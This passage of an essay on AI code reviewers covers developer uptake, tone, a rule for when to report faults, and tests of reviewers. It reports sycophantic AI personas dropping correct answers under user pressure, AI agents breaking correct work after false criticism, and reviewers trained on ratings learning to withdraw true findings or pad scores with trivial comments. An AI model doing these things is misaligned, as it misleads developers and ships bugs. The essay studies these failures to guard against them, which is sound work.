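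Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, found little effect in three other models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Neutral or very polite prompts usually did better than very rude ones, but the difference was statistically significant only in some humanities subjects and mostly disappeared when they combined subjects. Dobariya and Kumar (2025) suggested that more advanced models might ignore tone, but this remains a guess because none of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

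The experiments were also very different from code review. The prompts put an insult before a question and required a single-letter answer with no explanation. A coding agent usually reasons at length, runs the program and revises its work, so it has many more chances to recover from a distracting sentence. This evidence gives no good reason to insult an AI author or to expect flattery to help.

Whether the criticism is true probably matters much more than its tone. Farrag cites a 2026 study by Mao and colleagues in which AI agents damaged verifiably correct work after being told it was faulty. Farrag's own results show how this could happen in code review. When the reviewing models rejected a correct program, they usually proposed a fix. Excluding programs that turned out to have bugs, 35 of the 121 fixes (29%) failed the tests or didn't run. An AI author that accepted such a fix would break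 working code, however politely the reviewer suggested it.

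## What makes people act on an AI reviewer's comments?

Field data suggest that developers mostly want an AI reviewer's comments to be correct, fit the purpose of the change and come with a fix they can apply. It's harder to say how much tone matters, because the large studies didn't measure it. The one experiment that varied an AI assistant's manner found differences in people's ratings of the assistant but not in the quality of their work.

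### Four tools on GitHub

*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* covers 16 AI tools that review pull requests, but only four produced enough comments to compare. The paper compares 4,486 of their comments with 1,166 by human reviewers in the same 51 projects over the same periods. One AI model judged whether each comment made a specific, actionable point. If it did, a second model checked the comment against later edits to the file and judged whether anyone had addressed the point.

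Developers acted on 60% of the human comments and 0.9% to 19.2% of the AI ones, depending on the tool. These are percentages of all comments, including praise and vague advice such as "Suggest to test thoroughly", although the paper's text describes them as percentages of "valid" comments, meaning specific and actionable ones. Among actionable comments with a clear outcome, the figures rise to about 79% for humans and 1.1% to 25.7% for the AI tools. Vagueness therefore doesn't explain the gap, but false alarms might, since a comment can be specific, actionable and wrong.

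The most successful tool, from the company CodeRabbit, attaches each comment to particular lines, as a human reviewer would. ChatGPT-CodeReview, the most widely used of the four, reviews a whole file at once and puts its comment after the last change, so the developer has to work out which line each point refers to. Developers acted on 4.2% of its comments. Commenting on particular lines isn't enough by itself, because developers acted on only 6.5% of the comments from another tool that does so. The prompts differ too. CodeRabbit's has more than 400 words, including an instruction to avoid generalities, while ChatGPT-CodeReview's is a request for a "brief code review" that is open to any suggestions, which probably leads to weak ones.

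Developers acted on 23% of actionable AI comments that were more than half code, compared with 4% of those with no code. For human comments, the rates were 90% and 71%. This may be because pasting in a proposed fix takes less work than designing one, though faults with a short, obvious fix may also be easier to deal with however the reviewer describes them.

The paper also recommends concise comments but gives little evidence for this. The correlation for length fell below the paper's own cut-off for a meaningful one, and length wasn't among the ten most important features in the analysis of AI comments alone.

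Some of the differences depended more on the developer than on the comment. ChatGPT-CodeReview's success rate was 12.8% when someone asked for the review and 6.8% when it ran automatically, presumably because people who ask for a review are readier to use it. Developers with the fewest previous contributions to a project acted on 16% of AI comments, while those with the most acted on 3%, perhaps because experts make fewer of the mistakes that a simple tool can find. The underlying model also mattered. ChatGPT-CodeReview's success rate was 16.4% with GPT-4 and 5.5% with GPT-3.5, though both models are now very old.

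A developer may act on a comment after first rejecting it, as one exchange shows. CodeRabbit's tool suggested that a test should check whether a thinned-out set of measurements still covered the same period as the original. A senior developer replied that the test didn't need this, and then that an exact comparison would fail because of rounding. The tool proposed a check that allowed for rounding, and the developer adopted it. Keeping the sound part of a suggestion and correcting the faulty part is more useful than insisting or backing down.

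### Newer tools and higher numbers

Newer AI reviewers can search the rest of a project and run other checking programs before they comment. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,073 comments by one such reviewer, CodeRabbit, in 239 projects. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, referred 7.3% to colleagues for discussion and rejected 56.3%.

These figures cover only comments that somebody replied to, about 9% of the 332,693 that CodeRabbit made. A developer who agrees can fix the fault without replying, while one who disagrees has a reason to explain why. The AI model that sorted the replies also had instructions to count a reply as a rejection unless it clearly accepted the comment or called in a colleague. Both factors probably inflate the rejection rate. On the other hand, the sample leaves out comments that developers ignored.

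Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,713 comments by three AI agents in 341 Python projects and checked instead whether anybody had marked the discussion as resolved.

| Study | Comments included | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* | English comments by four tools on merged changes | A later edit deals with the comment | 0.9% to 19.2% |
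| Lin and colleagues | CodeRabbit comments that drew a reply | The reply accepts the comment | 36.4% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex | Somebody marks the discussion resolved | 72.9%, 67.2% and 54.8% |

The rates in the table aren't comparable, so they don't establish rapid progress. A developer can mark a discussion resolved just to clear it away, without changing any code. Developers also accept comments but leave the discussions unresolved. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions in which a developer had replied, and found that the developer had accepted the comment in 114.

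Tracking one tool with one measure gives better evidence of progress. The share of CodeRabbit comments that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025, or roughly 12 points in total. The data end there, so today's rate may be higher.

### Why developers say no

Lin and colleagues sorted the 17,500 rejections by the reason in the developer's reply.

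| Reason for rejecting the comment | Share of rejections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 43.3% | CodeRabbit warned that a page would load data endlessly, but the server already prevented this |
| Deliberate trade-off | 23.7% | It asked for error handling in code that was only a prototype |
| Developer's preference | 18.3% | It suggested shortening some repetitive tests that the developer found readable |
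| Outside the purpose of the change | 10.0% | It raised a styling problem in a change that only reorganised one component |
| Already dealt with | 4.7% | It reported a problem that the team was already tracking |

Most of these comments would have been rejected however they were worded. The warning about endless loading was labelled "Critical", but the fault didn't exist, and a friendlier tone wouldn't have changed that. Wording could help more with trade-offs and preferences, which account for 42% of the rejections, because those suggestions were often technically sound but the developer had a reason not to follow them.

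Giving the reviewer more of the project to read would prevent only some of the false alarms. In 43.4% of them, CodeRabbit had misunderstood the code it was commenting on. For example, it warned about two missing imports in a function the developer had already removed. In another 43.0%, it had misunderstood how the system was supposed to work, and in 10.3% it had missed something in another file. However, the categories depend on what developers wrote, so a real bug that a developer wrongly dismissed would count as a false alarm.

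Developers gave similar reasons in the 470 unresolved discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read. In 112, the developer said that the code was that way on purpose, and in 67 that the suggestion was wrong. Experienced contributors, who are the most likely to know why the code looks as it does, gave 81 of the 112 replies about deliberate design. In 11 discussions, developers dismissed the comment as worthless, sometimes rudely. One replied, "No it isn't, go home copilot you're drunk", which is the source of the paper's title.

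### What predicts that a comment gets used

Cynthia and colleagues also tested which features of a comment were associated with success. They counted a comment as successful if a person resolved the discussion or said that they had made the change. The feature most strongly associated with success was a code suggestion that the developer could apply directly on GitHub. Comments with one succeeded 75.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those without. After adjustment for the comment's other features, the odds of success were 1.62 times as high with a suggestion, which is equivalent to raising a 65% chance to about 75%.

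A comment's length made little difference overall to whether developers used it, though it mattered somewhat more for comments about bugs than for comments about style and structure. An AI model also scored each comment for clarity, relevance and conciseness, and the comments developers used scored about the same as those they didn't. Developers were slightly more likely to use comments that cited a rule, gave an example or named a benefit.

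Together, all of these features predict very little. Given one comment that developers used and one they didn't, the statistical model would rank the used one higher 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other factors must mostly determine whether developers use a comment. An obvious candidate is whether the comment is correct, which was not among the model's inputs.

It did not measure tone either. Neither did the earlier study of GitHub tools, which examined 36 features of comments, code, projects and authors. Lin and colleagues sorted comments by subject, not tone. Measuring tone in data like these might reveal little anyway, because commercial AI reviewers are rarely rude. Researchers would have to create hostile AI comments to have enough for a comparison.

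### What developers say about tone and length

*Engagement in Code Review* (Alami, Cassee and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how developers react to an AI reviewer's manner. In the study, 20 software engineers each submitted code they had written, received reviews from other participants and one from ChatGPT-4o, and discussed the reviews in an interview.

Engineers described some human feedback as "harsh", "brutal" or "horrible", and said they had to deal with their feelings before they could address the comments. Some told themselves that the reviewer meant to help. Others avoided the reviewer, and one said he tries not to work with aggressive people. Engineers had to manage their feelings much less with ChatGPT's reviews. One found its criticism easier to accept because she didn't think it would ever be harsh.

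But the AI reviews took more mental effort to read. They were long, and their points didn't always fit the code. One engineer liked that ChatGPT mentioned what he had done well, but generic compliments made others lose interest.

About a year later, Alami and colleagues interviewed 15 of the engineers again and showed each a new ChatGPT review of the same code. This time the prompt specified the format, tone and purpose each engineer had said they preferred, and whether the review should be easy to take in. Most liked the new version better, usually because it was shorter and more direct. One said, "I would love it if somebody gave me this review." Two others wanted more detail.

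The new reviews differed from the old ones in tone, length, format and purpose, so we can't tell how much tone contributed. The engineers commented mostly on length and layout. They were also giving opinions on old code for a study, not deciding what to change before a release.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers about AI reviewers they use at work. They interviewed 24 people at a large software company, most of whom review a great deal of code, and surveyed 2,590 others in the summer of 2026. Of those who answered questions about AI comments, 53% found them too wordy or complex at least half the time, 54% said they missed important issues that often, and 42% complained of nitpicking.

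In the survey, 26% of respondents had told an AI reviewer to change the length, tone or format of its comments, or had seen colleagues do so. The survey combined these three in a single option, so it doesn't show how many wanted a different tone and how many just wanted fewer words. Newman and colleagues also asked people which of the methods they had used or seen helped most. They estimated a 1% chance that this one would come first, compared with 20% for running several reviews or several agents on the same change and 11% for giving the AI the team's own expectations. These are opinions about what helps, and controlled tests have found that two looks by an AI reviewer aren't reliably better than one.

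Another 34% had adjusted the tone of their prompts to try to make the AI's findings more accurate. The survey doesn't show whether this worked, and the experiments on rude and polite prompts give little reason to think it did.

The same survey suggests that AI has made criticism hurt somewhat less. 31% of respondents agreed that authors now take comments on their code less personally, and 12% disagreed. Interviewees suggested that authors feel less attached to code an AI wrote for them, and that criticism hurts less when it comes from a machine. One reviewer said they could tell an author that "it's the AI that's complaining about your code, it's not me". If that's right, an AI reviewer can be direct where a human colleague would have to be careful.

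But taking a comment less personally doesn't make anyone act on it. In the survey, 45% said that authors left AI comments unanswered at least half the time. One interviewee said early versions of the company's AI reviewer raised so many pointless issues that people learned to ignore it. Another let an AI reviewer post automatically until colleagues complained that it was much too verbose. That developer now runs it privately and sorts through the comments first.

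### Randomized trials of AI feedback

The studies of GitHub can't show what would have happened without the AI's comments, but randomized trials can. The largest is the one at ICLR described earlier, in which a language model commented on randomly chosen peer reviews. Reviewers could ignore the comments, but 27% of those who received them revised their reviews, adopting more than 12,000 suggestions in total. The revised reviews grew by about 80 words on average, and researchers who didn't know which version was which found them more informative. Reviewers chosen to receive feedback also had longer discussions with the papers' authors.

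The trial is good evidence that private, optional AI feedback can get busy experts to improve their work. The system ran automated tests on its feedback and sent only what passed, which may have helped. But everyone who received feedback got the same kind of message, so the trial can't show whether a blunter or warmer version would have persuaded more of them. Longer reviews also aren't necessarily more correct.

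FeedbackWriter suggests comments on students' essays to teaching assistants, who can use, edit or discard each one. In a randomized trial in a large university course, students whose teaching assistants had these suggestions produced better revisions than students whose assistants didn't. Teaching assistants can remove false alarms before students see them, much as the developer with the verbose AI reviewer now does for colleagues. The result is therefore stronger evidence for AI comments that a person has checked than for comments that go straight to the author.

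### Accuracy and approval

The best evidence on an AI assistant's manner comes from *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), which tested GPT-5.4-mini with four personas. The "objective" persona was told to put accuracy first, correct errors directly, skip unnecessary praise and keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. It was also told to be "direct and respectful, not combative", so it was at most blunt, not harsh. Two sycophantic personas, one mild and one strong, were told to agree with the user and reassure them. The default persona had no special instructions.

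Naveed and Fain first tested the personas without human participants. On ordinary knowledge questions, all four scored between 53% and 54%. But when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the objective persona ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic persona and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

In another test, closer to reviewing, the personas commented on arguments, poems and mathematical work, with and without a remark from the user such as "I really like" this. The quality of the work was the same either way, so the feedback given with the remark should have been the more positive of the two about half the time. For the default persona, it was more positive in 94.7% of the pairs where a judge could tell them apart. The objective persona was less affected, but still clearly so, at 65.2%.

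Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the personas. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | Objective | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the conversation | 3.76 | 4.41 |
| Trust in its information and reasoning | 3.73 | 4.26 |

People also thought the objective persona treated their views less respectfully, rating it 0.78 points below the default after statistical adjustment. Its rating of 3.7 was still closer to "agree" than to neutral, but people consistently preferred the others. They didn't rate the sycophantic personas significantly higher than the default, perhaps because the default was already so agreeable.

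We can't conclude that people disliked the objective persona's tone, because it disagreed more as well as sounding more direct. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their design can't separate the two. Policy questions also have no agreed right answer, so a participant who found the assistant unhelpful may have been justified. In code review, by contrast, a developer whose payment page crashes can check whether the reviewer is right.

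In the other experiment, 198 people wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about a noisy neighbour. Each person got feedback from one of the personas at least twice and revised the email themselves. Another AI model graded every draft from 0 to 5 without being told which persona had given the feedback.

People who worked with the objective persona added about 15 words to their emails on average, compared with 9 for the default and 7 for the mildly sycophantic persona, but the emails' final quality grades did not differ significantly between personas. The objective persona's estimated effect on grades was +0.03 points relative to the default (confidence interval −0.13 to 0.18), so any real difference was probably small.

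This is weak evidence that manner never matters. Emails of this kind are easy to write, and people improved by only about 0.3 points under any persona. All four personas also shared instructions to point out problems of clarity, grammar and completeness, which may have made their feedback more alike. A review in which the author must accept an unwelcome fact, such as a security hole in finished code, would be a harder test.

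### What happens if ratings train the reviewer

Companies often use people's ratings to choose between versions of an AI system or to train it further. A company that used satisfaction ratings to choose between Naveed and Fain's personas would pick the default over the objective one. It would lose 22 percentage points of accuracy under pressure without being able to tell from the ratings.

In code review, the pressure comes from the code's authors. An author who wrongly insists that every customer has a saved card will probably be happier if the reviewer withdraws its comment about the crash, so training on author satisfaction could reward withdrawing it. If that training also made the reviewer warmer, its accuracy might fall further, as accuracy fell in the experiments on warmth training.

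Counting how often developers act on comments is better than asking whether they liked them, but it can mislead. One developer told Newman and colleagues that AI comments sometimes make no sense but sound plausible, so people change the code and introduce new problems. An AI reviewer trained to get its comments adopted would be rewarded for those changes.

The reviewer might also learn to prefer trivial comments. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, the few comments with no explanation had the highest success rate, 83.7%. Most of them were about documentation, formatting and names, which are easy to fix and rarely worth arguing over. A reviewer could raise its score by reporting more misspelled names and fewer possible crashes.

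Filtering out unpopular comments carries a similar risk. Lin and colleagues trained small models to predict which CodeRabbit comments developers would reject, so that a team could hide those comments in advance. The best model caught 87% of the rejected comments, and developers had rejected 68% of the comments it flagged. If developers would reject 56 of every 100 comments, as they did in the full data, the filter would hide about 49 of them, along with about 23 of the 44 comments that developers would have accepted or discussed.

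A safer method is to measure accuracy first, for example by planting known bugs in code and having simulated authors dispute the reviewer's correct findings. A company could then use user ratings to help choose among the reviewers that find the bugs, raise few false alarms and don't back down when they are right.

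## How should an AI reviewer word its findings?

An AI reviewer should decide what to report before deciding how to word it. It should look for faults, estimate how likely each one is to be real and how much harm it would do, choose which ones to report, and only then write the comments. That way, a request for a friendlier or harsher review can't change which bugs the author hears about.

Sashiko, an AI system that reviews changes to the Linux kernel, works in eleven stages, according to *Sashiko*, the Linux Foundation's public description of the project. The first seven examine the change from different angles, such as memory leaks and security. The next three merge duplicates, drop concerns that the code contradicts, filter out false alarms and estimate severity. The last turns the confirmed findings into a polite email.

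In the project's own test, Sashiko found 53.6% of the bugs behind 1,000 recent kernel fixes. The sample excluded any bug that people had caught in review, so human reviewers would have scored zero however good they were. The result therefore doesn't support the project description's suggestion that Sashiko is already above the human level.

### When to report a fault

Let p be the probability that a fault is real, B the benefit of reporting it if it is, and C the cost of the report if it is a false alarm. Silence gains and costs nothing, so reporting is worthwhile when

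pB > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and therefore

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a developer writes a script that deletes expired cards from the payment site every night. The reviewer notices that the script treats a card with no expiry date as expired, so it would delete every saved gift card. The reviewer estimates a 70% chance that this is a real fault, because it can't tell whether any customers have saved a gift card. One of the script's variable names may also break the team's naming rules. The table's figures are invented but plausible, and show the team's time in minutes.

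| | Deleted gift cards | Doubtful variable name |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the fault is real (p) | 70% | 40% |
| Benefit of reporting a real fault (B) | 2,400 | 2 |
| Cost of a false alarm (C) | 30 | 5 |
| Report if p is above | 30 / 2,430 = 1.2% | 5 / 7 = 71% |
| Expected gain from reporting | 1,671 | −2.2 |
| Decision | Report | Leave out |

The decision about the gift cards stays the same even if these numbers are far off. If other tests would have caught the bug half the time, B falls to 1,200 and the threshold rises only to 2.4%.

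Neither calculation includes courtesy. The reviewer's tone doesn't change how likely the script is to delete gift cards or how much the variable name matters. Hostility could raise C, because a developer insulted over a nonexistent bug may lose more than half an hour. But the reviewer can avoid that by leaving out the insult and still reporting the suspected bug.

Under the rule, a reviewer should also report even a 5% chance of losing the cards. Twenty such comments would include about one real bug and 19 false alarms. Catching the bug would save 2,400 minutes, while the false alarms would take up 570. But an author who has read several false alarms may not read the next comment carefully. A reviewer that can run the script on test data should do that first, since a few minutes of computing may settle the question without using anyone's time.

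The harm from a false alarm also depends on who has to deal with it. On its alignment blog, OpenAI argues that a company shouldn't release exactly the same model it uses to check answers during training. Under the rule, one reason may be that a false alarm in training doesn't waste a developer's time, so C is lower and the model can report weaker suspicions.

### Where the probability comes from

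The reviewer's own confidence is a doubtful source for p because AI models often label false findings as serious. A record of past comments is probably better. Kernel networking developers can collect one through netdev's *AI Review Results* page, where they can mark an AI review as emailed, a false positive, a false negative or an ignored nitpick. Separating false positives from nitpicks is useful because they call for different remedies. A false positive means that p is too low, and a nitpick means that B is too low.

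The share of an AI reviewer's findings that are true may vary within a project. In a May 2026 argument about Sashiko, one kernel developer put its false alarms at roughly 80–90%, and another replied that 80–90% of the findings they had seen were true. Both figures were impressions rather than counts, but if both were right about their own areas, only about 15% of the findings the first developer sees would be true. To justify a comment there, flagging a real bug would have to do at least 5.7 times as much good as a false alarm does harm. For the second developer, that ratio would have to be only about 0.18, so a single threshold for the whole kernel would suit neither of them.

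### Every comment uses up attention

So far the rule covers each comment separately, but every added comment leaves less attention for the others. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 39% of respondents said AI reviewers left too many comments at least half the time. One interviewee had their AI present findings one at a time because they couldn't stand scrolling through 15 at once.

Suppose every comment, true or false, costs the author A minutes of attention that other findings needed. The threshold becomes

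p > (C + A) / (B + C)

If A is 2 minutes, the threshold for the variable name is 7/7, or 100%, so the reviewer should leave that finding out even if the reviewer is certain of it. The threshold for the gift cards rises from 1.2% to 1.3%.

Minor comments are a particular risk with AI. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites research in which reviewers with AI assistance reported more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones. Gushchin and Brewer (2026), in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*, argue that review, not writing code, has always limited the speed of large open-source projects. If so, a long list of minor comments takes up the time these projects can least spare.

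According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, its coding agent, Codex, posts only high-priority issues, labeled P0 and P1, on GitHub. A limit like this will hide some real but moderate bugs. A reviewer could instead put minor points in one collapsed list below the serious findings, though this is an inference, and no study seems to have compared the two approaches.

### What a finding should contain

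A comment on the gift cards might read:

"Line 120 needs a fix before merging because it treats a card with no expiry date as expired, so tonight's run would delete every saved gift card. I ran the script on the test data and it deleted all 12 gift cards. I couldn't check whether any customers have saved one. Could you skip cards with no expiry date?"

The comment has seven parts, and the evidence for them is uneven.

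| Part | In the example | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Line 120 | Observational and mixed, from four tools on GitHub |
| Trigger | A card with no expiry date | Inferred |
| Consequence | The script deletes every saved gift card | Observational: developers used comments that named a benefit slightly more often |
| Evidence | The test run deleted all 12 | Inferred from cases in which a test exposed a false alarm |
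| Confidence | What the reviewer couldn't check | Inferred from experiments on how people read vague probabilities |
| Requested action | Skip cards with no expiry date | Observational: comments with a ready-made fix succeeded more often |
| Label | Fix before merging | Inferred |

Education research supports detailed feedback in general. But nobody seems to have randomly added or removed these parts of an AI reviewer's comments to see what developers do.

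Confidence is the hardest part of a finding to word, since hedging can hide a fault the reviewer has confirmed. The reviewer can avoid this by naming the fact it couldn't check. "This might delete gift cards" doesn't tell the author what is in doubt, while "I couldn't check whether any customers have saved a gift card" gives them a question they can answer in a minute. The severity label should reflect the harm and the text should explain the doubt, since losing the cards would be just as serious if the reviewer were only 10% sure.

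Labels are necessary partly because review tools differ in whether an author must address a comment by default. The book chapter *Critique* explains that Google's review tool of the same name marks comments as unresolved unless the reviewer chooses otherwise, so the author must address them. On GitHub, comments from Copilot don't block merging, so the author can leave an unlabelled one unaddressed.

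### What existing guides recommend

Google's *How to write code review comments* advises reviewers to discuss the code and not the developer, especially when a point might upset someone. In its bad example, the reviewer asks why "you" used threads (a way of running parts of a program at the same time) when there was "obviously" no benefit. In its good example, the reviewer explains that the threads add complexity with no performance benefit that they can see, and asks for single-threaded code. The second comment is more polite, but it also states the harm, requests a fix and makes clear the limits of what the reviewer knows. Those additions may account for most of its advantage.

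Google also tells reviewers that they needn't design the fix, because developers often learn more by working it out and know the code better. An AI reviewer can write a fix with little effort, so saving effort is no longer a reason to leave it out, though the argument about learning still applies.

Conventional Comments is a proposed format in which each comment starts with a label such as "issue", "suggestion" or "nitpick", and may add "blocking" or "non-blocking". The guide suggests asking a question when the reviewer isn't sure a problem exists. It says that adding "suggestion:" to "This is not worded correctly" dramatically changes the tone, but the author learns what is wrong only when the reviewer adds, as in the guide's fuller example, that the text should match the marketing page. Neither this guide nor Google's cites an experiment to support its advice on wording.

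The guides differ on praise. Conventional Comments recommends trying to include at least one sincere compliment per review, and Google encourages reviewers to say what they liked and why. Mintlify's *code review*, a third-party guide to Codex, describes comments that are matter-of-fact and neither accusatory nor overly positive. The matter-of-fact approach seems safer for an AI reviewer, because a model told to find something to praise will do so even when nothing deserves it. Specific praise can still be informative, as in "Keep the new test for refunds, because it's the only one that covers partial payments."

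Under the same Codex guide, reviewers should not exaggerate a bug's severity and should state the scenario in which it occurs. They should also leave out problems for which they have no concrete evidence. That last rule is sensible for style points, but a reviewer who sees even a small chance that the code will delete customers' data should test for it before dropping the concern.

Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code* is mostly about the substance of the reviewer's findings, not their wording. Several agents look for different kinds of fault, and a later step checks their findings against how the code behaves. Each comment is labeled "Normal" for a bug to fix before merging, "Nit" for a minor issue or "Pre-existing" for a bug that was there before the change. By default, the reviewer looks for bugs that would break the product, not for formatting problems.

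The "Pre-existing" label lets a reviewer report a serious fault without blaming the person who changed the nearby code. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a reviewer finding an older bug in the storage software TrueNAS that silently wiped a store of encryption keys every time the system synchronised. A reviewer that looked only at the new lines would have missed it.

### How to report that nothing is wrong

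A clean result also needs careful wording. In May 2026, kernel developers discussed whether the Sashiko bot should keep sending "Reviewed-by" tags, which express the opinion that a change has no serious problems left. Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, objected that a bot "CANNOT MAKE a Reviewer's statement of oversight". The person who wrote the rule said they had been thinking of human reviewers when writing it. The bot stopped sending the tags during the discussion, and suggested replacements included a plain sentence saying that the tool had found nothing and a separate "AI-analysed-by" tag.

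An AI reviewer that finds no bugs can accurately write "I found no faults", but not "This is safe to merge". Suppose 10% of changes contain a bug, and the reviewer finds 53.6% of the bugs and raises no false alarms. About 4.9% of the changes it passes will still contain a bug, so a clean result roughly halves the risk. The comment could also mention what the reviewer didn't examine, such as how the code behaves on particular hardware.

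### Who should choose the tone?

Users should probably be able to choose the tone, because they want different things from a review and courtesy doesn't affect whether a fault is worth reporting. They could choose how long the comments are, whether the comments include thanks, and how directly each one opens. The setting shouldn't change which faults the reviewer reports, or the severity, evidence, confidence and requested action it gives for each.

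One way to keep tone from changing a finding is to store the finding as a fixed record before applying any tone. A second step writes the comment from that record, and a third checks that the comment still contains every part of it. Asking a single model to "review this warmly" is riskier because the instruction might affect its judgement as well as its style. The three-step design is an inference from the experiments on warm models, and no published test has compared the two approaches in code review.

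A request for a "brutal" review is ambiguous because the user may want fewer compliments, more reported faults or insults. A strict prompt can also produce many more false alarms. Separate controls for the wording and for what the reviewer reports would be clearer.

The second control belongs to the team, because bugs affect everyone on it. In Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a technical lead writes a file that defines which findings count as important, which are nits and what to skip. If each code author could change these definitions, someone in a hurry could label a security hole a nit. The findings don't approve or block a change by themselves, and the code's owner still has to approve it.

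Someone having their own code reviewed in private may enjoy insults, and that is largely up to them. In a shared discussion, an insult may also affect the people who witness it, so a reviewer that posts publicly shouldn't offer a hostile mode, although nobody has tested how people respond to hostility from an AI reviewer.

### Novices, experts and AI authors

Novices have the most trouble recognising a false alarm. In April 2026, Buchwitz (2026), in *[PATCH net-next] docs*, proposed telling kernel networking contributors to check Sashiko's findings and fix the valid ones before a maintainer had to pass them on. Another developer, Fernando Fernandez Mancera, worried that inexperienced contributors would work on problems that weren't real. Laurent Pinchart wrote that he would resent being told to act on such a tool's output unless a maintainer had sorted through it first. Buchwitz agreed to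 soften the wording.

In the reporting rule, C is higher for novices. If a novice needs 15 minutes instead of 5 to dismiss a false complaint about a variable name, the threshold rises from 71% to 88%. If they need two hours instead of 30 minutes to investigate the gift cards, the threshold for that finding rises to only 4.8%. Novices should therefore get fewer doubtful minor comments but the same serious ones, with an explanation and a quick way to check each finding. Where possible, a more experienced colleague should filter the comments first. The trial with teaching assistants supports this filtering, though it concerned essays, not code.

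Experts often have a reason for code that looks wrong, so an AI reviewer can word an uncertain finding as a short question. Experts don't need null values explained, but they may need to know which rule or outside system the finding refers to. OpenAI describes a notification in its own code that was marked experimental, which might suggest that developers were free to change it, but another OpenAI product already relied on it. The team had written a rule about such cases, and Codex can cite a team's rules in its findings. A citation gives the expert something specific to accept or dispute. Citing rules is plausibly an improvement, though the evidence is only observational.

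An AI author needs evidence for each finding, because it may otherwise "fix" code that works. It doesn't need reassurance, and insulting it has no reliable benefit. In a research tool, Anthropic has an AI reviewer check Claude's work and show the claim, the evidence and a link to the relevant passage for each finding. Claude then either corrects the work or explains why the finding doesn't apply. The option to disagree is important because an author that must comply will also act on false alarms. For code, it is also sensible to require the AI author to reproduce the failure before changing anything, though this too is an inference.

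An AI reviewer may not know whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that kernel maintainers decided in October 2026 to stop requiring a label on AI-assisted changes. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, contributors should understand their entire submission and be ready to answer review comments. So even a comment on AI-written code should make sense to a person.

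### Three tests for developers

To test whether a tone setting affects the substance of a review, a developer can plant known faults in some programs, leave others correct, and run the reviewer on all of them under each setting. The share of faults found, the number of false alarms and the severity labels should stay about the same across settings. AI reviewers can report different bugs on the same input, so the developer should also run one setting twice to see how much the results vary when the tone doesn't change.

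A small test can easily show a difference that is due to chance. Suppose a neutral setting finds 60 of 100 planted bugs and a warm one finds 54, with 10 found only by the neutral setting and 4 only by the warm one. If the settings were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 18% of the time. With 500 bugs and the same rates, the split would be 50 to 20, and one at least that uneven would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. The developer should also check that programmers can identify each fault and its fix from the comments alone, in case one setting describes them too vaguely.

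Another test keeps the code the same and changes the description of its author. The reviewer might be told that a student, a senior engineer or an AI wrote it, or see a man's name on one copy and a woman's on another. None of these descriptions changes whether the code has a bug. A Japanese blog post by suwa_nobu, *AI に「確認済み」と書いたコードを渡すと、AI のレビューは甘くなるのか* ("Does AI review become lenient when the code is marked 'verified'?"), uses a similar design. It compares reviews of a file containing five planted bugs, with and without notes such as a claim that tests had already verified the code. With only five bugs, each missed bug lowers the score by 20 percentage points, so a serious test needs many files.

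The last test uses a simulated author who objects to a correct finding without new evidence, such as by repeating "I've looked at this and it's fine." The reviewer should keep the finding and say what evidence would lead it to withdraw the finding. Naveed and Fain did something similar with factual questions, but there seems to be no published version for code review. The test also needs false findings that the author refutes with real evidence, such as the line that already skips gift cards. Otherwise, a reviewer that never admits a mistake would get a perfect score. The developer should count downgrades as well as withdrawals, because an author who talks the reviewer down from "Fix before merging" to "Nit" can still ship the bug.
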